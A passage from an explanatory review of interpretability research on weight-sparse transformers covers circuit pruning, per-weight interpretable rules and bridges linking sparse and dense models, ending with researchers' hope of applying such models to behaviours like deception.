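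In another test, the model had to add the right pronoun to sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the answer is "him" (Leo). The examples used for pruning always had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Only the first method works when both names have the same gender. On such sentences, the complete model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the pruned circuits gave it a probability close to zero. These circuits were small and accurate on the examples used to find them, but they did not describe how the model worked.

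Drori blames the pruning, not the sparse training. Drori also replaced missing activations with zero instead of their averages, which made the circuits smaller and perhaps less faithful than those of Gao and colleagues. Still, the comparison of circuit sizes is less reliable if pruning can create circuits that the model doesn't use.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid pruning by testing one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, record where the model's predictions change, and have a language model write a rule for those places. On new text, they restore the weight only where the rule applies. A good rule recovers at least 75% of the weight's effect, while restoring the weight everywhere else recovers at most 25%. These are the shares of nonzero weights with a rule that held up reliably:

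| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Dense model with the same design as Drori's | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 0.4% |

This evidence supports the claim that sparse training makes networks more readable, and it doesn't rely on the circuits that Drori criticises. But even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no such rule. Some of these weights may need a longer description, and others have effects too small to measure reliably.

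### Do sparse networks show what ordinary ones do?

Gao and colleagues offer some evidence that sparse and dense networks work alike. Long nested lists also caused errors in dense models of similar capability. Sparse and dense models tended to do badly at predicting the same tokens, and they agreed about as closely as two dense models trained from different random starting weights. But these are similarities in behaviour, and the skull networks show that networks with nearly identical outputs can work very differently inside.

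In a more direct test, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at each layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The dense model therefore has directions that play a similar role to the sparse model's channels. But training had pushed the sparse model to match the dense one, so the result is weaker evidence about sparse models trained alone.

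There is also good reason to expect sparse and dense networks to learn different methods. In modular addition, changing the attention mechanism was enough to switch networks from the Clock algorithm to the Pizza algorithm. Removing 99.9% of the weights is a much bigger change, and it could favour methods that need few connections over those a dense network would learn.

Korznikov and colleagues show that a sparse layer and a dense layer can do the same calculation. They trained a dense layer to imitate their sparse one, and each dense unit ended up mixing about 150 of the sparse units. If ordinary networks are compressed versions of sparse ones, as the superposition hypothesis suggests, their units should be mixed in the same way. The experiment shows that such compression is possible, but it started from a sparse network, so it can't show that ordinary training arrives at the same features.

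Two other studies look for sparse structure in ordinary models. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits built from the units of existing language models are as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoders. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate a trained weight matrix W as a product AB, where A and B are mostly zeros. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a path that reads from a few units and writes to a few others. In models of up to 27 billion parameters, this method gave circuits with fewer connections than the main alternative at equal accuracy. If these results hold, dense networks may be more like sparse ones than they look. But neither result by itself makes the circuits readable, and the approximation in the second study could create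 some of the sparsity reported.

Leo Gao, who led the OpenAI study, writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that having to train a special model is a drawback, but he accepts it because the circuits are so clean. He and his colleagues hope to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3 and use them to learn what to look for in larger dense models. They also suggest training bridged sparse models on narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, which would take fewer resources than explaining a whole model. But they accept that more capable models may handle complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.
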